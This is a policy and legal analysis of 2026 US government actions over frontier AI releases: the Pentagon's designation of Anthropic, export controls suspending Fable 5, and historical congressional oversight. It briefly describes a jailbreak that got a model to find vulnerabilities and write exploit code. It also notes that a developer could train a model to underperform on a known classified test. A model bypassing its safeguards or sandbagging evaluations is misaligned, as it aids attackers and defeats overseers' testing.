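Anthropic replied that it could not see, alter or switch off a model once it had delivered it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before use. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the company had helped to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The two restrictions had been in force when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance, so they had not seemed dangerous then.

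Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could buy from a supplier without restrictions if it wanted one, and that Amodei had offered to help it switch. Instead, officials had tried to cut the company off from customers that had nothing to do with the military. Anthropic said this was retaliation for its public criticism and violated the First Amendment, and that the government had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

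#### The rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the statutes send challenges to different places.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
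| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Final ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful |

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the § 3252 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's directives. On April 8, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing military purchases during an active conflict.

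Lin gave her final decision on August 27. She found, mainly from the officials' own words, that they had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written in a memorandum that the risk grew as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The officials' behaviour did not suggest that they feared sabotage either. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national defence only days before he declared it a danger. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also held that the government should have heard Anthropic first, that the company was not a supply chain risk under § 3252, and that the statute did not allow Hegseth to ban unrelated business. She rejected one major claim, that Trump's directive exceeded his constitutional powers, and accepted that the Pentagon could choose whichever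 supplier it liked.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trained restrictions into Claude, which counted as manipulating it. On his reading, § 4713 does not require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that he found the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough for due process. He concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

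Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

The two courts could both be right about the statutes, since "any person" covers more than "an adversary". The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and Lin's evidence on that point is hard to dismiss, because a contract dispute does not require a ban on business unrelated to the contract.

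Katsas makes a good point that a supplier that can train a model to refuse requests can affect a weapon without touching it after delivery. Testing might miss a rare refusal. But every frontier developer can do this, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The difference was that officials distrusted Anthropic, and they had explained their distrust largely by what the company said in public.

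Katsas's reading of "manipulate" is also very broad. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests that Congress had hostile acts in mind. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats that concerned it. If designing a product to refuse some requests counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude any developer whose safety training it disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* draws a similar conclusion about domestic suppliers. On Katsas's reading, a purchasing statute that Congress passed in 2018 for another purpose would give the executive considerable influence over how developers train their models.

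On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of November 20, the court had not decided. Morse expects it to grant the rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are a small sample, but the breadth of the panel's reading is another reason to expect a rehearing.

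### What lawsuits can do

Anthropic's lawsuits achieved a good deal. In February the President and Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and from all business with military contractors. By the end of September the exclusion covered only the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for it. A company that displeases the White House can therefore expect some protection from judges, particularly when officials state their motives publicly on social media, though a more careful administration would leave less evidence.

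A developer can lose business even when the courts move quickly. Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements. By then more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a government contract. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide an expedited case. The Pentagon had told its staff in early March to remove Claude within 180 days, a period that ended about three weeks before the ruling. Even if the full court now sides with Anthropic, the Pentagon will probably have already replaced much of what it removed. A new model might be out of date within a year, so a suspension that a court overturns after six months harms the developer almost as much as a lawful one.

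Courts can also act only when somebody brings a case. Anthropic had the money to litigate on two fronts and feared losing billions of dollars in revenue if it did not. A smaller developer might accept the government's terms, as might a large one that needs the same officials to approve its next contract. When a developer agrees to delay a model after a call from the White House, there may be no formal decision for a judge to review. The voluntary commitments of 2026 are mostly beyond the courts for this reason, although officials who used threats to obtain them would run a legal risk. In 2024, in a case about the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce businesses to suppress somebody else's speech.

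Even when someone does sue, judges are cautious about national security. They have good reason to be, since they cannot easily tell whether a classified threat is real, and people could die if they guess wrong. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to a prediction about what Anthropic might do, and almost any AI model with military uses could support such a prediction. Judges would probably defer most on decisions about cyber and biological capabilities, where the evidence is mostly secret.

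Courts can also stop an official from overstepping much more easily than they can make one act. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. If a president ignored test results showing that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a lawsuit would be unlikely to force him to act. Under present laws, courts therefore offer little help to those who fear that the White House will be too lenient with developers.

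Congress could change some of this by setting deadlines for court decisions, requiring officials to give written reasons before or soon after they suspend a model, and letting judges see classified test results in private. Such requirements proved useful in the San Francisco case. Under § 3252, Hegseth had to consult procurement officials, explain in writing why less intrusive measures would not work, and notify Congress. Lin could check his actions against those requirements, and the government conceded that it had made procedural errors. A judge reviewing an order to withhold a model would have no such requirements to apply unless Congress had written them.

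## How the White House controlled model releases in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold its two newest models from foreigners, and within hours nobody in the world could use them. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Yet on June 2 Trump had signed an executive order that, by its own terms, did not authorise any licensing of AI models.

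### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, so it let only a handful of organisations use the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The announcement started the process that led to the June order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

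On May 21 Trump dropped an earlier draft of that order, which would have asked developers to give the government access to their models for 90 days. The version he signed twelve days later, Executive Order 14409, asks for up to 30 days, Tom's Hardware reported.

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until August 1 to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could give the government early access to a model, ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model, and help the government choose the trusted partners who would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

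In the White House text, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though some press accounts described them as a wait before public release. The order sets no date or condition for the public release that follows. The plan was to give defenders a head start, not to decide which models the public could have. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

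The licensing clause, Section 3(c), is also narrower than it sounds. It does not forbid officials to use their powers under other laws, which Section 5(a) preserves. The June 12 controls therefore did not violate the order. Still, a developer reading the order in early June could reasonably have concluded that developers could decide when to release their models.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check each exchange and block answers that might help an attacker. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only selected partners who defend computer systems could use it.

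In the weeks before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic look for ways around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), they spent thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

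Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company it now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

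The letter did not apply to Americans, but they also lost access because Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

An export law normally gives a president little control over what companies sell to Americans. In this case it gave him complete control, because the developer had not verified its customers' nationality and could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too. A developer that verified nationality in advance could keep serving Americans under a similar order, but every user would have to show identification to use a chatbot.

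### Two accounts of the danger

Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's side in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, as given by David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which he described as giving users something close to a working cyber weapon. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export controls were a reluctant last resort.

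Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It called the order a misunderstanding. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect.

Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. At least eight models could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could have repeated the tests and contradicted the results. Sacks's claim is harder to check because the government did not publish its evidence.

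Officials had a reason to act before they were sure. A jailbreak that reveals minor flaws today might reveal serious ones next week, after more people have tried it. Anthropic itself says the model beneath Fable's safeguards finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. But the same reasoning applies to other developers' models. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

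This selectivity made people suspect a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon was already in court over its designation of the company as a supply chain risk, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. But Hegseth's enthusiasm is poor evidence of Lutnick's motives, and Amazon's researchers had raised a real technical question. It is unclear from the public record whether officials would have treated a favoured company the same way.

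Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He denied that officials had acted on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said they had relied on "our evaluation of the risks", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if the researchers changed their minds after longer tests, or if they judged the safeguards strong but the underlying model still too dangerous, and publishing the centre's findings would have settled the matter.

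### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The restriction applies at once, without the public notice a general rule would need. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, and they often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

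He cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. For either to apply, Commerce had to establish three things.

| What Commerce had to establish | Argument for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
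| The model is a controlled "technology" | The term includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks | The letter did not identify any such items |
| Using the model over the internet is an export | Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy of it | Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export |
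| The risk justified covering all foreigners | Hostile intelligence services could use the models to break into computers | The regulation names particular countries, including China and Russia |

The second point is the weakest. Companies have relied on those three opinions for years, and Commerce still has them on its website, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had the power. Legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt, but the department's published position was that remote use fell outside the controls.

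Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a foreigner in the United States access to an AI model should not count as an export just because users could copy the model from its answers, which engineers call distillation. Distillation is a real worry, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of it. But export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the running version of an ordinary program as an export, even though an engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from it.

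Rozenshtein suggested a better theory for the government. Commerce could treat a dangerous answer, rather than access to the model, as the export, since instructions for breaking into a power company's network might count as controlled technology. That would support a rule against particular kinds of answers. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if Fable's safeguards could not stop those answers, which Anthropic and the government disputed. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought it sounder than the one behind the supply chain designation. That assessment is fair for controls on the model's weights but generous when applied to a letter aimed at ordinary users.

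Commerce could also have acted more openly. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department could identify the technical features that worried it and publish a temporary control on any model that had them. Every developer would then know the threshold. The government would also have faced the question of why Fable was over the threshold and its competitors were not, which it avoided in June.

### What a court could have reviewed

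An export control based on a doubtful reading of the law can still be hard to challenge, because Congress exempted such decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The exemption has two exceptions, and both concern penalties. Commerce must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil fine, but not before it tells a company that it needs a licence.

This gives more protection to a company that disobeys than to one that complies. The National Academies found the same pattern under the previous export statute, where exporters could get a court to review an enforcement action far more easily than other decisions. Anthropic could in theory have left Fable running, waited for a fine and contested it, but no sensible company would do that when its executives could face criminal charges.

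The exemption may also be broader than national security requires. In 1991, ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, questioned a similar exemption in the older law. It noted that much of Commerce's export work resembles ordinary licensing, and that the general law on agencies already has exceptions for military and foreign affairs. Congress still kept a broad exemption when it rewrote the statute in 2018.

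Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued before Anthropic did. The Next Web (2026) reported that on June 23 Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute. Such claims can sometimes proceed despite the exemption. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

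The controls lasted 18 days and ended a week after Legion sued, so no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. Commerce can therefore make the same claim again, an advantage that a short restriction gives the government even when its legal argument is weak.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Within a week, on June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capabilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that, as they read it, the 2018 act requires before a control on emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that there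 had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. He was describing the department's usual practice with these letters, which does not fully answer the members' question about a separate requirement in the statute.

The government lifted the order in stages. On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, including some that operate and defend critical infrastructure, and for their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. He wrote that the talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", and the company had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, which makes sense because the government knew who would use it.

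On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

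Whether that trade was worthwhile depends on which account of the danger is right. If Amazon's technique was a first step towards something worse, the government got a valuable fix in under three weeks. If other models could already do everything the technique unlocked, the product is now more obstructive for users and attackers have lost almost nothing. Anthropic's evidence suggests the second account is right, at least for the technique in the report.

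Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported. This is an odd standard for an export control, because it could cover anything from resistance to hackers to the political slant of the model's answers. Anthropic's own list of commitments was more specific:

- early access for government testers to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them;
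- prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- joint research teams, and computing power for the government's own tests;
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and most of it was probably sensible. But the June order had asked developers to offer early access voluntarily, and Anthropic was now offering an expanded version while the government decided whether the company could sell its best product.

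### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had already shown the government the model's capabilities, and at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8, twelve days after the announcement, that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release.

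The administration had no published procedure for this. The August deadline for the voluntary framework had not arrived, and the June order does not provide for officials to approve a public release. OpenAI called the limited preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. The government apparently did not cite a statute, write an order or set out conditions in public, so OpenAI would have had trouble identifying a decision to challenge in court.

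The GPT-5.6 case is better evidence than the Fable controls for the claim that the White House now licenses models. Commerce had a specific report about Fable and used a legal instrument, however stretched, whereas a request was enough for GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as wanting more time to study the model or a better relationship with a large customer. But two weeks earlier it had seen what happened to a competitor that, by Sacks's account, refused a request to withdraw a model.

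At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's pathway. Reminding companies that they could be penalized for skipping the voluntary process made it much less voluntary.

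### The framework nobody has read

The administration finished the voluntary framework roughly on schedule but kept it secret. Several senators wrote to ask for details, and no published version appears in October's accounts of the administration's AI plans.

Trump's order requires only the benchmark to be classified, and that secrecy is easy to defend. Hackers who knew which tasks the NSA used to test models could use them as a list of valuable targets, and a developer who knew could train its model to do badly on them. Without helping an attacker, the government could publish the rest of the framework: who may ask for a delay, how long it can last, what happens when the company and the testers disagree, and how officials choose trusted partners.

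Companies chosen as partners gain a commercial advantage. A bank that gets a model a month early can repair its systems while its competitors remain exposed, and a software company can build products on it before anyone else. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical political example in which the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but excludes the Democratic National Committee. It presents no evidence that this has happened, but argues that outsiders would have no way to find out.

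### A licensing system in practice

Critics on the left and the right reached similar conclusions. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner wants Congress to take over, and given the president's record of retaliation, he fears what this president in particular would do with that power.

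In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) opposes any approval system for AI on libertarian grounds. He expects politics and established companies to corrupt such a system, even one modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and answer to Congress. In Londoño's view, the White House has created a similar power without those limits. Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned from journalists that another company had raised the alarm.

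They are right about the lack of rules. A company preparing a release in July 2026 could not look up what would make its model too dangerous, how long a review would take or where to appeal. Londoño goes too far when he says the episode shows that companies that do not submit to testing will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch. If Sacks is right, the company got into trouble for refusing to withdraw the model afterwards. This is arguably worse for other developers, since it means taking part in the tests does not protect them.

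"Licensing" may also imply too orderly a system. Under a licensing system, every developer has to apply and gets an answer. The evidence from that summer is one order and one request, affecting two companies within a month. It suggests that officials intervene when something worries them, which is less burdensome for most developers than licensing but also less predictable.

The case for the administration starts with a real danger. Anthropic had kept the first Mythos from the public, and Mayer Brown, though doubtful about the law, accepted that the public record gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The government acted three days after the release, faster than Congress could have. It restored access for critical infrastructure within two weeks and for everyone within three, and no company lost its product permanently. Even the Center for American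 Progress grants that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar.

This is good evidence for letting somebody act quickly, but weaker evidence for the way officials acted. They had helped to test Fable for weeks before the launch, when a delay would have been much less disruptive than recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The recall also took Mythos 5 away from allied countries and from the security teams for whom Anthropic had released it. Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, so it objected mainly to the procedure.

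The June 2026 episode showed that an official could take a leading model off the world market in an evening by sending a private letter, without consulting other departments and without a judge ever ruling on it. That matters even if every official acted in good faith, because a later one may not. But a single episode cannot show how often presidents would use this power, or whether they would use it against their friends. Nobody knows whether the controls prevented an attack, since no known attack used the Amazon technique and Fable was offline for most of June. The quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic also makes it harder to generalise, because a different president dealing with a different company might have settled the matter by telephone or published a rule.

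### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration moved towards asking companies to police themselves. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, promising internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is not legally enforceable, but Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

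The accord addresses a weakness that the June events exposed, since auditors who work inside a company all year should notice more than officials reacting to someone else's report. But a voluntary agreement cannot change the Commerce Department's powers under export law, so a developer that kept every promise in the accord could still receive a letter like the one of June 12.

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton. Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* adds Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. All of them belong to the executive branch, and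 the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Its known task is to coordinate and advise. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, review existing laws and recommend what the government should do. Nobody has announced that it can test, delay or ban a model. It could still become influential because it answers directly to the President and its members run departments that have those powers or can pressure companies in other ways.

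The Force first met in mid-October, when it adopted a charter and asked the President's council of science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. The biosecurity study would fill a gap, since the June order covers only cyber capabilities. Clayton told CNBC that the Force had also set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Officials met the accord's signatories again on December 3.

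Days before his appointment, Clayton rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and said that consumer protection and product liability laws, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws mostly help people after they have been hurt, so they would not have helped officials in June, who were trying to prevent an attack.

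He also compared AI with aviation, where the government promoted both flying and safety. In the Air Commerce Act of 1926, Congress directed the Commerce Department to encourage air travel, register aircraft, check that they were fit to fly and examine pilots. If the Force takes the comparison seriously, it will have to recommend legislation. If the deadline runs from Trump's announcement, its report is due around February 1, 2027, four weeks after Democrats take control of Congress.

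## What happened when Congress shared control of nuclear energy, intelligence and emergencies

Since 1946 Congress has tried several times to share control over executive decisions that are secret or urgent. It gave one committee great power over nuclear energy, required presidents to report covert operations, and reserved a right to overturn emergency declarations and large arms sales. Congress had the most influence when it learned of a decision in advance and controlled money or laws that the executive needed. It has almost never succeeded in overturning a decision afterwards.

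### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

In the autumn of 1945 the War Department drafted a bill to create a powerful atomic energy commission, close to the military, whose members the President could rarely dismiss. President Truman first supported the bill but privately withdrew his endorsement when his advisers saw how much authority he would lose. Senator Brien McMahon wrote an alternative, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004). It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the President could remove, and a Joint Committee of Congress to oversee them. The act barred private companies from using the technology commercially.

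Congress therefore let the President control the commissioners and gave itself an unusually strong committee. A similar arrangement for AI would be consistent with *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 2026 ruling on dismissals, because the committee would belong to Congress.

The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each nine from one party. The act required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee could enforce this because it had several ways to make a refusal costly:

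- All bills on atomic energy went to the committee. When the two houses passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise.
- Its senators held the hearings on nominees to the commission. They agreed to confirm John McCone as chairman only after he had assured them that he shared their views on how to run it.
- It had about 20 staff when the law limited most committees to ten, and it could also borrow the commission's experts.
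- From 1951 the commission had to put certain decisions, such as sharing secret data with another country, before the committee and wait 30 days.
- In 1954 Congress extended the duty to inform the committee to the Defense Department. It also began to require the committee's approval for new construction, and by 1963 for all of the commission's spending programmes.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more access to secrets than any other committee. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years before he joined it in 1971, and only then learned how many atomic weapons the military had and where it kept them.

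Despite these powers, the committee was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began to press a cautious commission to expand its programmes. The Congressional Research Service attributes its later dominance to personalities and circumstances as much as to the statute. Congress could therefore copy most of the statute for AI and might still not get an equally dominant committee. It could not copy any power to cancel decisions without the President's signature, because the Supreme Court ended such powers in *Chadha*.

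### A committee that wanted more reactors

A 1961 study by Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal found that the essence of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was a "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted the country to have more nuclear weapons and nuclear power. That made them effective, but it also made them poor judges of whether reactors were safe.

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private industry and gave the commission three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial reactors and protecting the public from them. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), by two historians at the agency that now regulates reactors, says these jobs proved incompatible. The Joint Committee made the conflict worse. Its Democratic majority thought industry was moving too slowly, and in 1956 two members introduced a bill to make the commission build six reactors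 itself. The bill narrowly failed, but it put the commission under pressure to show results.

In January of that year a group of electricity companies had applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The commission's outside safety experts reported that they did not have enough information to be sure it could operate there without danger to the public. The commission did not tell the Joint Committee, which found out in June when Thomas Murray, a commissioner worried about the project, revealed the experts' conclusions at a budget hearing and described them to Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman. The commission then offered the committee a copy of the report on the condition that it be kept confidential, and the committee refused. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy but did not get one. In August the commission approved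 construction by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting.

The commission had failed in its duty to inform Congress about a question of public safety, and a dissenting commissioner had to correct the failure. This is a good argument for putting several people in charge of an AI testing body, even if the President can dismiss them all. If a single director wanted to hide a bad test result, there would be no colleague of equal rank to reveal it.

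Private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and companies were reluctant to build without more. Anderson acted on what Murray had told him by attaching his reforms to a bill that provided another $500 million in government insurance. From 1957, the safety experts had to publish their reports on reactor applications, and every application required a public hearing. The commission disliked these changes but did not fight them because it wanted the insurance.

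The commission withheld bad news again in 1971. Its researchers in Idaho had been simulating a loss of cooling water in a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency coolant escaped through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the methods used to predict what would happen in an accident. The commission tried to keep the tests secret, even from the Joint Committee. Walker and Wellock point out that the committee and the power companies were pressing the commission to license reactors faster at the time. Officials have less reason to report a safety problem to overseers who will be annoyed by the delay it causes.

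Most of the pressure on safety came from a state, scientists and judges who knew fewer secrets than the Joint Committee but did not share its enthusiasm for reactors. In 1969 Minnesota ordered a power plant to keep its radioactive releases to about 3% of the federal limit. Two scientists at a commission-funded laboratory then claimed that the federal limits could cause thousands of extra cancers a year. Most radiation experts thought they greatly exaggerated the risk, and the federal courts held that Minnesota could not set its own limits. Even so, in 1971 the commission proposed to cut permissible releases about a hundredfold, partly to reassure the public. That July a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had read a new environmental law far too narrowly.

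By the early 1970s, critics said that letting the Atomic Energy Commission both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power was like letting a fox guard the henhouse. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Nixon asked for a separate agency, partly because he hoped it would license plants faster. The Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on October 11, 1974, made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for safety and gave research and development to another agency (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

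Both houses abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977. By then, some of its own members had begun to doubt the case for nuclear power, and House committees had taken over parts of its work. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause had called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

This history is a reason to be cautious about Clayton's aviation model, in which the government both promotes an industry and makes it safe. A congressional committee just as eager to promote AI would add little protection, even if it were well informed.

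### From the Church Committee to the Gang of Eight

In the 1950s Senator Mike Mansfield proposed a similar joint committee for intelligence. The CIA objected in *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* that congressional committees exist to investigate and recommend laws, and that controlling an executive department is the executive's job. The Senate rejected the idea in 1956. For almost two more decades a few senior legislators supervised the CIA informally and rarely asked it hard questions.

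Congress changed course in December 1974, the month the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. A new law, the Hughes-Ryan amendment, let the CIA spend money on a covert action (a secret attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American role) only if the President found the operation important to national security and reported it to the relevant committees. The next month the Senate set up a committee under Senator Frank Church, which documented plots to kill Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders, the CIA's opening of Americans' mail, and the FBI's campaign to discredit Martin Luther King. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

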